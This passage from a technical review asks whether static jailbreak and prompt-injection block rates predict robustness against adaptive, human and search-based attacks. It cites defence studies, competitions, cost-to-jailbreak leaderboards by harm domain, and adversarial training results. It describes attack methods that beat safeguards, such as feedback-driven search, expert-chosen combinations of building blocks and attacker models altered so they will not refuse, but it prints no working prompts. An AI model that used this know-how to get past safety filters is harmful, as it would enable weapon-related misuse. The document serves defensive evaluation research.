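MELON and PIGuard blocked the template every time, but the search still got past them in most cases. PIGuard held up best, though the model completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it.

On this model, the fixed template put the defences in roughly the right order (the two columns of success rates have a rank correlation of about 0.8), but it was a very poor guide to how strong any of them was. On GPT-5 Mini it didn't help with the order either, because it never succeeded, with or without a defence, and so gave the same 100% block rate in all eight cases. The search succeeded between 47% and 81% of the time on that model.

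A short adaptive test can mislead in the same way, by making a weak defence look robust. When an attacking model trained itself against Data Sentinel, its early attempts all failed. Midway through training, it found a few prompts that partly worked, then quickly refined them until it could beat the defence.

### Feedback, budget and number of tries

The study doesn't directly test whether a high block rate on mutated prompts holds up against stronger attacks, because mutated prompts were only some of the many static or weak attacks in the original evaluations. The stronger attacks also differed from the originals in several ways, since they used feedback, had much larger budgets, and were designed by people who could read how each defence worked. The search had up to 800 queries per scenario, so part of its advantage over a single template may come from the number of tries. In the tests of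 filters, the attacker saw the filter's confidence score, which an outsider normally wouldn't. Nasr and colleagues say they were studying whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break.

Their search attack mutated prompts, much like GPTFuzzer. But it had no short list of operators, and unlike GPTFuzzer it learned from failures. A second model graded each attempt from 1 to 10 and commented on it, so a promising failure could lead to a better prompt. The researchers noticed no completely new strategy in the attacks it produced. Known tactics worked once the search had fitted them to the defence, which suggests that an attacker can go beyond a fixed set of mutations without inventing a new strategy.

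Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, come closer to isolating the effect of feedback. They had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro attack themselves and one another in 21 scenarios about prompt injection and leaked secrets. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could see how the defender had responded in earlier ones, while the defender started afresh each round.

| Defender | Attacker succeeded in round 1 | Attacker succeeded by round 15 |
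|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

Extra tries alone could produce a rise like this, so Jain and colleagues ran a control on three of the scenarios, giving all attackers 15 tries. Attackers succeeded in 13 of 36 battles when they could see their earlier attempts and the responses, and in 0 of 36 when they couldn't. The sample is small, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

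The near-zero rates in the first round are weaker evidence than they look, because Jain and colleagues had adjusted the scenarios so that successful attacks would tend to emerge over several rounds. The control is better evidence, since both groups faced the same scenarios. It shows that a model can block a whole series of uninformed attempts while its responses still reveal enough for an informed attacker to succeed.

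### Three defences with the same static score

A study from June 2026 tests more defences under matched conditions, though on much smaller models. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, compared seven existing defences and one of their own, RETA, on AgentDojo. They ran five fixed attacks on 420 cases each and six adaptive attacks on 40 cases each. The results below are for Qwen3-4B:

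| Defence | Fixed attacks, average | Adaptive attacks, average | Most successful adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 32.1% | 57.5% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% | 50.0% |
| MELON | 3.9% | 20.8% | 30.0% |
| MetaSecAlign | 3.5% | 12.5% | 25.0% |
| RETA | 2.9% | 2.9% | 7.5% |

From the 420 cases, He and colleagues chose 40 in which a simple fixed attack had already succeeded against the undefended model, because running adaptive attacks on all 420 would have taken too many resources. A rise from the first column to the second could therefore come partly from using cases that are harder to defend.

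Comparing each defence with the undefended model on the same cases avoids this problem. PIGuard cut the success rate of the fixed attacks to a tenth, but did no better than no defence against the adaptive attacks. On Llama 3.1 8B, it also cut the fixed attacks' success rate, from 13.5% to 2.5%, but the adaptive attacks succeeded slightly more often with it than without it. Against the adaptive attacks on Qwen, MetaSecAlign kept more than half of its benefit and MELON kept about a third.

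PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign had almost the same score against fixed attacks, so a developer could not have used that score to predict which would resist adaptive attacks. He et al. think the weaker defences fail because they judge whether incoming text looks like a known injection, and an attacker can change how the text looks without changing its instructions. RETA instead trains the model to check whether its next action follows from what the user wanted.

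RETA's result shows that a low static rate can be accurate. But 7.5% is only 3 cases out of 40, so the true rate could be as high as about 20%. The six attacks were also general methods from earlier work, and most were limited to a few hundred queries or fewer. Several of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had looked just as good in their designers' tests.

### Human attackers

People were finding jailbreaks by hand before there were tools for it. In 2024, Scale AI released a collection of human jailbreaks that, as Jain and colleagues note, were developed over whole conversations. Nasr and colleagues compared people with automated attacks by holding a prompt injection competition with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. The more than 500 participants could watch the model work and earned more points for shorter prompts, but they were not told whether a defence was running.

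The competitors beat every challenge. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that the search attack had also tried, whereas the search succeeded in 69% of them. The search missed nine scenarios that people could break, even though it was one of the strongest automated attacks available. The comparison somewhat favours the humans, because it counts hundreds of people as one attacker and gives the search a single run. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two.

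However, most individual attempts failed. Nasr and colleagues give success rates per submission for 30 combinations of a model and a defence. The median is about 3%, and 23 of the 30 are below 10%. Three round to zero, probably because these rates also required the model to finish the user's own task. Treating the submissions as a test set would have given a typical block rate of about 97%, even though attackers broke every defence.

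Those rates are also a poor measure of how much the defences helped. In 17 of the 30 combinations, submissions succeeded more often with the defence than without it. Different people attempted each challenge, and a competitor who had found a working prompt had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions of it, so the higher rates probably don't mean that the defences weakened the models. An average over human attempts depends on who is attacking and what they are trying to achieve, just as an average over mutated prompts depends on the generator.

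### Average and worst case

A block rate is an average over prompts, but an attacker needs only one prompt that works. If prompt i succeeds with probability qᵢ, and a test contains N prompts, then

average success rate = (q₁ + q₂ + … + q_N) ÷ N

worst case = the largest qᵢ

The block rate is an average, so it shows very little about the worst case. Suppose two models each block 99.9% of attempts, on average, across the same 1,000 prompts. On the first model, one prompt always works and the other 999 never do. On the second, every prompt works one time in a thousand.

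| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Block rate | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Success rate of the best prompt | 100% | 0.1% |
| Average tries for the first success | About 500 | 1,000 |
| Average tries for 50 successes | About 550 | 50,000 |

The first success takes the attacker about as much effort on both models. After that, the attacker can reuse the prompt on model 1 or post it online, but has to start again each time on model 2. This is why a *universal jailbreak*, the testers' term for an attack that works on almost any harmful question, is dangerous.

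Real models seem closer to model 1. Jain and colleagues replayed the attacker's exact inputs from 62 successful battles. The replays worked 67% of the time against the model that was originally beaten but only 12% of the time against the other two, so an attack found on one model often fails on others.

The low transfer rate also means that a static test can overstate a model's robustness. A tester who collected the attacks that had beaten one model and tried them on another might see a block rate near 90%, even if the second model were just as vulnerable to attacks fitted to it. The result also depends on which model the attacks were made for. Attacks found on GPT-5.4 worked against Gemini in 26 of 36 replays, but attacks found on Gemini worked against GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114.

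Mutation tools can provide some information about the worst case if testers report the best template's success rate. GPTFuzzer's best template against Llama-2 worked on 60 of 100 questions, which is more informative for an attacker than the average over every template it tried. Because the tool picks the best template after seeing the results, testers should try that template again on new questions. Even then, its success rate is only a lower limit on the worst case, since a better prompt may exist that the tool never found or couldn't make.

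### Deployed systems

Companies' products have more layers of protection than most of the defences above, and the best evidence about them comes from timing how long experts take to break them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests leading models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, describes two models released six months apart, the second of which took experts about 40 times as much effort to jailbreak. The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes this as an increase from minutes to several hours in the time needed to find a universal jailbreak. AISI still found weaknesses in every system it tested.

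The report's summary doesn't compare automated block rates with the expert times, so we can't tell from it whether a mutation test would have predicted the improvement. It may not have. If both models already refused nearly every mutated prompt, their block rates would be almost the same, as happened with the fixed template on GPT-5 Mini, even though one model withstood the experts for ten minutes and the other for several hours.

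The 40-fold figure also applies only to certain kinds of harmful request. Xander Davies of AISI says in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that companies have concentrated on some kinds of misuse, and that his team can still get past the safeguards on other requests in about ten minutes. He says a model can look very robust in its developer's published results, and then people quickly post examples of toxic output. In such cases the developer's test doesn't predict what attackers do because it covers the wrong goals, however good its mutation operators are.

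The expert time needed to jailbreak a model also depends on the tools available. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A defence that takes a person hours to break may take much less work once somebody has written the right program.

The evidence about Claude Fable 5 changed within days of its release. Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026 with safeguards that pass queries on some topics to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that they activate in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure describes everyday use and doesn't predict how well the safeguards will resist attacks. On 12 June, Europa Press' *Vulneran la seguridad de Claude Fable 5 en menos de 48 horas* (2026) reported that a security researcher had got past the filters within two days, but the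 report relies on the researcher's own claim.

By July, Anthropic had added a new classifier. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that it blocks the jailbreak technique that had led to US export controls "in over 99% of cases". This is good evidence that Anthropic fixed that problem, but the figure covers only one known technique and doesn't show how the model would do against a different one.

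### Raising the attacker's cost

Even if attackers can eventually beat a defence, a developer can reasonably aim to make that slow and expensive. An attack that needs several hours of expert work will put off many people who would have spent ten minutes on it. It also gives the provider more failed attempts to notice and more chances to close the attacker's account. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI measures safeguards by what it costs to break them, and two of the four models it tested broke for under $300 each.

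The benefit of a defence depends on how much more effort an attacker needs. PIGuard more than tripled the median number of queries against Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 13 to 46, but that is still an afternoon's work for a person and much less for a program. A developer who tested only the fixed template would have seen its success rate fall from 30% to zero, and would not have guessed that attacks could still succeed with so few queries.

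Many misusers probably copy prompts they find online, perhaps with small changes, rather than search for new attacks. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters have practical value against "unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks", although they don't measure how common those are. Even people with a reason to be inventive often do something simple. The red-teamers who attacked Anthropic's classifiers mostly reworded harmful questions.

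A block rate on mutated prompts approximates how well a defence stops people who copy known jailbreaks, because their prompts come from the same seeds and differ from them in similar ways. Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a model. Of these, 950 only copy known prompts, which work for 60% of them on an undefended model, and 50 search for their own and always succeed. If a defence stops 98% of the copiers and half of the searchers, successes fall from 620 to 44, a reduction of 93%, even though someone who searches for new prompts still has a 50% chance of success.

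The gain lasts only as long as the searchers keep their methods to themselves. If one of the 25 who succeeded posts a prompt that works for 60% of the people who copy it, the total goes back up to 595 until the developer blocks the new prompt. Protection against copying then depends on how fast the developer responds, which block rates don't measure. For the most serious misuse, such as help with a weapon, the few people prepared to spend days on an attack may matter more than all the others.

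## Do mutation-based tests rank models as other attacks do?

Someone choosing between two models may only need to know which will hold up better against new attacks. Suppose model P fails on 1% of a tool's mutated prompts and 20% of new attacks, while model Q fails on 3% and 45%. Both models fail on new attacks at least 15 times as often as on the test, but the test still ranks them correctly. A test could therefore be useful for comparing models even if all its percentages were wrong.

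Nasr and colleagues' results gave this idea some support, since a fixed template ranked the defences in roughly the right order on Gemini 2.5 Pro, though it tied them all on GPT-5 Mini. Each ranking compared different defences around the same model. People more often use such scores to compare models, and several teams did so in 2026.

### Random and expert combinations

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes how FAR.AI tested the flagship models of four companies. The testers collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 can carry a harmful request on their own, 21 add something to it (such as a persona), 17 transform the text, and 6 are fixed follow-up messages. The blocks work much like mutation operators and allow more than 100 million valid combinations. All the attacks are static.

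The team drew 1,000 combinations at random, spread evenly over the 23 blocks that carry a request. An experienced red-teamer built 500 more from the same blocks, choosing those that tend to work in practice. There were 72 harmful goals in each of five domains. A combination counted as a *universal jailbreak* if it succeeded on at least 75% of the goals in at least one domain. To save money, the team first tried each combination on 8 goals per domain and continued only in domains where it succeeded on at least half.

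| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

When an expert chose the combinations, the share that worked rose from 6% to 77% on Grok and from 2% to 46% on Gemini. A developer who tested only random combinations would have badly underestimated how often the same blocks could work, but would have ranked the two models correctly.

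Timm and colleagues also compared average success rates for Grok and Gemini in each of the five domains. Across the ten model-domain pairs, the random and expert results had a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. They conclude that the expert exploited the same weak points as the random search, but more effectively.

### The cost of finding a jailbreak

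The leaderboard also ranks models by the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak. The simplest estimate divides the money spent testing a model by the number of universal jailbreaks found, which gives about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

A second estimate imitates an attacker who takes combinations in random order, screens each on 8 goals, tests the survivors on about 100, and stops at the first one that proves reliable:

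cost = price per query × queries per combination × combinations tried × redundancy factor

If 10% of combinations pass the screen, for example, the attacker spends an average of about 17.5 queries on each. The redundancy factor corrects for jailbreaks that are minor variations of each other. Timm and colleagues measure the similarity of two jailbreaks by dividing the number of blocks they share by the number that appear in either, ignoring any block that every candidate contains. For n equally reliable jailbreaks, the factor is the sum of the similarities over all ordered pairs, including each jailbreak with itself, divided by n. Ten jailbreaks with no blocks in common have a factor of 1, and ten with identical blocks have a factor of 10. Two jailbreaks with a similarity of 0.5 have a factor of 1.5.

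This resembles counting near copies of a prompt as one, but it doesn't fit the example's attacker very well. Someone who draws combinations at random will find the first of ten working ones equally soon whether or not the ten resemble each other. The factor makes more sense as an adjustment for how many distinct weaknesses a model has than as part of a literal price.

The corrected estimates are:

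| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | >$14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | >$14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |

Where the random search found nothing, Timm and colleagues calculated a lower bound the same way as for any test with no failures. The bound applies only to someone who searches these combinations at random.

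The ranking of the models is more stable than the estimated cost of breaking them. Changing the number of goals in the first screen moved Gemini's median cost across the domains from $285 to $3,300 and Grok's from $122 to $925, but Grok was always cheaper to break. The ranking of the domains is less stable. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* lists cyber as Grok's weakest domain, at $24, but in the corrected estimates it is the most expensive of the four domains in which the search found anything.

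### How much the agreement shows

The random and expert searches used the same building blocks, goals and judges, so their agreement is little evidence of how attacks made in other ways would rank the models. It shows only that choosing combinations more skilfully didn't change the ranking.

The correlation of 0.93 is also weaker evidence than it sounds. It is based on ten results from Grok and Gemini, and none from Claude or GPT. Only five of the 45 possible pairs of results compare Grok with Gemini in the same domain. The rest compare different domains, so the correlation mostly reflects which domains are weakest. Even if the ten results were independent, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7 to 0.98.

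Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because there were too many combinations and goals to run them on. They note that these attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where static attacks tend to stop making progress. The omission therefore matters most for the two models with no universal jailbreaks.

Judging errors may also have affected the zeros. Compared with human labels, the judges missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of other responses. If those error rates applied evenly, a combination would have to work on about 98% of goals to score 75%. In biology the judges missed a third of real jailbreaks, so even a combination that always worked would score only 67% on average. The misses can't have been spread that evenly, because ten expert combinations passed in biology on the older Grok 4.3. Filters are probably a bigger reason the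 random search found nothing in biology. On each of the four models, they stopped at least 80% of the biological requests before the model could respond, even without a jailbreak.

None of this undermines the large gap between the two pairs of models, but it does limit what a passing result means, as FAR.AI acknowledges in its *Minimal Standard for Safeguards*, published with the leaderboard. Under the standard, developers should ensure that no known or easily found version of these attacks reliably gets dangerous help. Timm and colleagues say that meeting the standard doesn't guarantee security, but that a model that fails it lacks defences other companies already use. That conclusion about failing models doesn't depend on predicting new attacks.

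### Static, persuasive and searching attacks

To find out whether different kinds of attack rank models the same way, a tester has to run them on the same models and goals. Franco (2026) did this at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I) in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*. The first version, from June 2026, covered Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and Franco later added Fable 5.1. The goals were 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories.

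The static attack applied six fixed operators, such as encoding or role-play, to each request. In the persuasion attack, a language model rewrote the request once to make it sound more reasonable, without seeing any of the target's responses. In the adaptive tree search, an attacking model wrote several versions of the request, a scorer rated the target's responses, and the search built on the most promising versions.

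| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static operators | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |
| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The static rates count individual prompts, while each tree search counts as one attempt however many prompts it sends. The number of tries therefore explains part of the difference, but not all of it, because the 80 static successes on Opus 4.8 covered at most 1.0% of the goals, compared with 8.5% for the search.

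Fable 5 resisted all three attacks better than Opus 4.8. The gap ranged from less than twofold under tree search to nearly fivefold with static operators and sevenfold under persuasion. Fable 5.1 did worse than Fable 5 under both attacks that Franco ran on it. It was also far more vulnerable to persuasion than Opus 4.8, but their tree search results are too close to rank.

Across the persuasion and tree search attempts, Opus 4.8 gave a non-empty response 91% of the time, Fable 5 56% and Fable 5.1 76%. Counting only the attempts that got a response brings the tree search success rates closer together, at 10.1%, 9.7% and 12.1% respectively, but the persuasion rates stay far apart, at 3.1%, 0.7% and 9.5%. Franco concludes that resistance to persuasion separates these models, and that much of Fable 5's advantage under tree search comes from declining to reply. However, an empty reply is still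 a failed attempt for an attacker, so the original rates better measure the robustness of the whole system.

The ranking also depends on the attacker's goal. With persuasion and tree search combined, attacks with cybersecurity goals succeeded 9.2% of the time on Opus 4.8 but only 0.3% on Fable 5 and 1.2% on Fable 5.1. Fable 5 did best overall but was the weakest of the three on misinformation.

### The effect of judges and attackers on the ranking

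Franco had five models from different companies check every apparent success, and counted it only if at least four classified the response as harmful. The panel rejected between 6% and 85% of apparent successes, depending on the target and the attack. In the tree search, it rejected 46% for Opus 4.8, 40% for Fable 5 and 6% for Fable 5.1.

Those differences change the ranking. The confirmed counts imply that the scorer flagged about 15.7% of tree searches on Opus 4.8 and 9.3% on Fable 5.1. A tester who trusted the scorer would have called Fable 5.1 much safer, but the confirmed rates are almost equal.

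The number of judges who must agree matters as well. These are the rates for persuasion and tree search combined:

| Judges who must agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least 3 | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| At least 4 | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 ranks first under every rule, but the order of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 depends on the rule. The panel saw only what the scorer had flagged, so it couldn't recover successes that the scorer had missed. Franco used a different scorer for the tree search on Fable 5.1 than in the first round, which may explain why so few of its flags were wrong.

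The attacking model changed between rounds too. Franco used a version of Qwen3 32B to attack the first two models and a version of the newer Qwen3.8 27B to attack Fable 5.1. Both attacking models had been altered so that they wouldn't refuse to write attacks. A better attacker could make Fable 5.1 look worse than its predecessor even if the two were equally robust.

Franco gives three reasons to doubt that the newer attacker explains the whole gap. First, the two attackers are similar in size and belong to the same model family. Second, a stronger attacker should have improved both attacks by a similar amount, but persuasion improved far more. Third, on child safety goals, the tree search succeeded less often on Fable 5.1 than on Fable 5 (5.5% against 10.2%). The second reason is not very strong evidence, because persuasion gets only one try and may depend more on how well the attacker writes,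 while a search can discard its bad attempts. Franco defends the direction of the change but not its size. Running the newer attacker on Fable 5 would settle the question.

### Fixed prompts and conversations

Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, compared many more models. In May 2026, they reported results for 15 closed models, each of which received 2,006 fixed prompts that used methods such as impersonation and paraphrasing. They also ran an average of about 470 attacks per model in which the attacker could adapt over several turns of conversation. These are the results for nine of the models:

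| Model | Fixed prompts succeeded | Adaptive conversations succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

The rank correlation between the two columns is only 0.4. Conley and Chang conclude that performance on single prompts does not reliably predict performance in longer attacks.

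Most of the disagreement comes from Amazon's three Nova models, which did much worse on the fixed prompts. Without them the correlation would be 0.89, but this is weak evidence because the remaining six models were chosen after seeing the results. An adaptive attacker could have opened each conversation with one of the fixed prompts, so the ability to adapt shouldn't have made attacks on Nova less successful. The two tests evidently also differed in their prompts, goals or ways of counting successes. The low correlation shows that the choice of test can change the ranking, but not that feedback caused the difference.

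Rankings from human attackers would be a useful third comparison. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports a public competition from November 2026 in which people attacked 24 models, with success rates per attempt from 0.3% to 11.4%. Gray Swan also runs jailbreak benchmarks on 54 models, so a researcher could compare the two rankings for models in both. But the benchmarks use attacks collected in its competitions, so agreement between the rankings wouldn't show that a test built from fixed operators can predict what people will do.

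### Large gaps and near-zero scores

Static and adaptive tests agree most when models differ greatly in robustness. FAR.AI's static attacks worked far more often on Grok and Gemini than on Claude and GPT. Conley and Chang found the same division among earlier versions of these models, with both fixed prompts and adaptive conversations. A buyer who used a static test to avoid the weakest of these systems would probably have chosen well. The Nova results suggest that this may not hold for every developer.

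Static tests are much less useful for choosing between strong models. In Conley and Chang's test, 55 of the 2,006 fixed prompts succeeded against GPT-5.4 and 44 against Claude Opus 4.5, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In the adaptive conversations, attacks succeeded more than twice as often on GPT-5.4 as on Opus 4.5. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Opus 4.8 or Fable 5, but Franco's persuasion attack succeeded seven times as often on Opus 4.8 as on Fable 5. Counting only universal jailbreaks hides some differences, because a combination that works on 70% of goals counts the same as one that never works.

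A larger sample can separate two very low rates. Suppose a tester sends 1,000 static prompts to each of two models whose true failure rates match Franco's figures for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. The tester should expect 1.7 and 0.4 successful attacks, respectively. If the prompts are independent, the test has about a 71% chance of ranking the models correctly, a 22% chance of a tie and a 7% chance of ranking them in the wrong order. Franco used almost 47,000 prompts per model, enough to make the order clear. But at rates this low, a judge that wrongly flagged 0.2% of responses would produce more false alarms than real successes on either model.

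Even a perfectly measured ranking would apply only to the static attacks in the test. For example, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored zero in FAR.AI's results. But when Timm and colleagues sent the harmful requests without any jailbreak, Anthropic's filters blocked all of them before Fable 5 could respond. OpenAI's filters blocked fewer than 3% of the chemical requests, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to refuse nearly all of those itself. An attack that hid a chemical request from the filters would therefore remove the protection that stopped it on Fable 5 but make little difference on GPT-5.6 Sol. Which system did better would then depend on how well Fable 5 itself refuses, which Timm and colleagues could not observe from these requests because the filters blocked them all.

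## How does training on mutated prompts change what a test shows?

When mutated prompts get past a defence, the developer will usually train the model or its filter to block them. This may make the defence stronger, but a high block rate on a later test with the same seeds and operators could mean only that the model or filter has learned to recognise that generator's output.

### Retesting with the same generator

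Goel and colleagues trained Gemma 7B on 1,171 prompts from their own tool, TurboFuzzLLM, that had jailbroken the model, each paired with a safe answer. Then they ran the tool again with the same budget of 4,000 queries. Before training, it had succeeded on all 200 questions, using an average of 7 queries for each. Afterwards, it succeeded on 26% of them and needed 76 queries per success. The old templates, which together had worked on all 100 questions in a second set, now worked on 35.

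TurboFuzzLLM wrote new templates in the second run and still had much less success, so the model hadn't just memorised the old prompts. But the training prompts came from the same mutation operators and the same two sets of questions as the tests. The model may have become better at recognising harmful requests, or only at recognising the style of TurboFuzzLLM's prompts. Neither test included harmless requests, so the model may also have started refusing more of those.

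Figures for another model, R2D2, show how much the choice of test can matter. Its developers trained it against GCG, an attack that uses the model's internal calculations to find a meaningless string to add to a request. Goel and colleagues list success rates on 200 questions for R2D2 and for Zephyr 7B, a comparable model without this training:

| Attack | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| Six close relatives of GCG | 79–83% | 0–0.5% |
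| Jailbreak templates that people wrote | 83% | 5% |
| Repeated rewriting by a language model | 70% | 58% |
| Tree search over rewritten prompts | 83% | 77% |
| TurboFuzzLLM | 100% | 99.5% |

The attacks had different numbers of tries, so the useful comparison is between the two models in each row. A tester who used only attacks related to GCG would have reported a block rate of at least 99.5%. The training also helped against human-written templates, which look nothing like GCG's strings, but it helped little against rewriting and hardly at all against TurboFuzzLLM.

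Software testers face the same problem when they keep writing tests until the suite catches every mutant. Meta's system, which Foster and colleagues describe, generates faults that the existing tests miss and then writes tests to catch them. Engineers accepted 73% of these tests in trials at Messenger and WhatsApp, so the method produces useful tests. But a suite built this way catches those faults by construction, so its score on them doesn't measure how many other faults it would catch. Measuring that requires faults that nobody used to write the tests.

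The problem is probably worse for models than for software tests. A test that kills a mutant has to check something the program does, whereas a model can learn to refuse a prompt because of an odd phrase in it.

### New variants and new kinds of attack

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, studied how well a developer could block an attack after seeing one example of it. They used six attack strategies. For each one, a language model wrote 1,000 imitations of the example, aimed at various harmful goals, and the researchers trained a filter on the imitations and harmless queries. On new prompts from the same strategies, the attack success rate fell by 99.6%. They also tested an altered version of each strategy, such as a different code for a strategy that encodes the request. On the altered versions, the success rate fell by 93.6%, so the fraction of the original success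 rate that remained was about 16 times as large.

Most of the filter's improvement came from training on imitations of the original examples. When the researchers trained it only on the originals, repeated many times, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time across both tests. Training with the imitations reduced that to about 1.3%, which is a good argument for training on mutated prompts. However, every altered strategy in the tests had a close relative in the training data, so the experiment doesn't show how well the filter would block a seventh strategy.

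Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, try to explain why models that resist elaborate attack strings can still fail when someone translates a request or changes its tense. Existing methods search hard for the most damaging small change to each training prompt, but the training prompts cover very little of what people could write. Their remedy is to train on prompts from a generator that can work backwards from a harmful answer to many different requests for it. They prove that

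|risk on real prompts − risk on generated prompts| ≤ 2Mε

Risk here means the model's average loss when an attacker can also make a small change to each prompt. M is the largest possible loss, and ε measures how much the generated prompts differ from real ones, from 0 (the same distribution) to 1 (no overlap). If M is 1 and ε is 0.05, the two risks differ by at most 0.1. But if a new attacker writes prompts that the generator almost never produces, ε is close to 1 for that attacker, so the bound is useless.

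Some recent defences have done well on attacks outside their training data. *AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the strength of selected components inside a model without changing its weights. Obidov, Yu and colleagues trained it on three kinds of harmful prompt (plain requests, human-written jailbreaks and GCG strings), then tested it on nine kinds, six of them new. Training on only 60 harmful and 60 harmless prompts raised OpenChat-3.5's rejection rate from 43% to 97%. Training on 15 of each raised it to 92%.

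This is evidence that training can carry over to other attacks, but those attacks may not have been very new. Judging by the methods the paper describes, five of the six appear to be relatives of GCG, a group that R2D2 also blocked almost perfectly. The sixth appears to rewrite the prompt repeatedly, and R2D2 did badly against that kind of attack. A model could average 97% over nine equally large groups and still fail on about a quarter of one group.

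Other researchers train without any jailbreaks. *Steering Beyond the Support* (ICML 2026) simulates the hidden states that a jailbreak might cause and trains a small add-on to push them back towards refusal. The approach resembles the training by Yu, Do and colleagues, who removed the refusal feature. With the add-on, attacks from six well-known families of jailbreak mostly succeeded less than 5% of the time on three models. *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses plain harmful requests to train a detector for models that read both images and text. The detector's average detection score on six kinds of attack was between 0.97 and 0.98, where 1 is perfect.

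The defence's training included no jailbreaks, so memorised training prompts can't explain these results. But the results cover only established attacks, and several defences that looked just as strong against such attacks failed when Nasr and colleagues tailored new attacks to them. Even without training on an attack family, a researcher can stop it from being a fair test of new attacks by trying many versions of a defence and keeping the one that does best against that family.

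Outsiders often don't know which prompts a developer used to train a finished product. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) therefore compared ten safety filters on published prompts and on 145 new ones that he wrote or commissioned. Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91% of the published prompts correctly but only 34% of the new ones, while the gap for Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B was 6.5 percentage points. Young suggests that some filters had trained on the published prompts. But many of the new prompts presented harmful requests as business or research tasks, which may be harder to recognise even for a filter trained on neither set. To distinguish the effect of training from the difficulty of the prompts, a tester has to compare results on the same kind of attack with and without training on it.

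### Leaving out one family at a time

Image recognition researchers began testing defences on unfamiliar kinds of attack before jailbreaks existed. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) objected that most defences had faced only small changes to an image's pixels. They introduced four new kinds of attack and found that existing defences gave little protection against kinds that weren't in their training. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) formally defines an unforeseen attacker as one who can make every change that the defence trained against and at least one more.

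For mutated prompts, S is what the training operators can produce, and a tester can imitate an unforeseen attacker by keeping some operators out of training:

1. Group the operators into families that work in different ways.
2. Train one copy of the defence on prompts from all the families.
3. For each family, train another copy from the same starting point without that family. Leave out chains that combine its operators with others, too.
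4. Test the copies on new prompts, using harmful goals that were absent from training, and on harmless requests.
5. For each family, take the success rate against the copy that never saw it and subtract the rate against the copy that trained on everything. The difference is the gap.

Suppose a tester does this with four families and gets these attack success rates:

| Family | Before training | Trained on all four | Trained on the other three | Gap |
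|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | 40% | 2% | 6% | 4 points |
| Role-play | 60% | 2% | 10% | 8 points |
| Encoding | 50% | 1% | 35% | 34 points |
| Splitting the request | 50% | 3% | 41% | 38 points |
| **Average** | **50%** | **2%** | **23%** | **21 points** |

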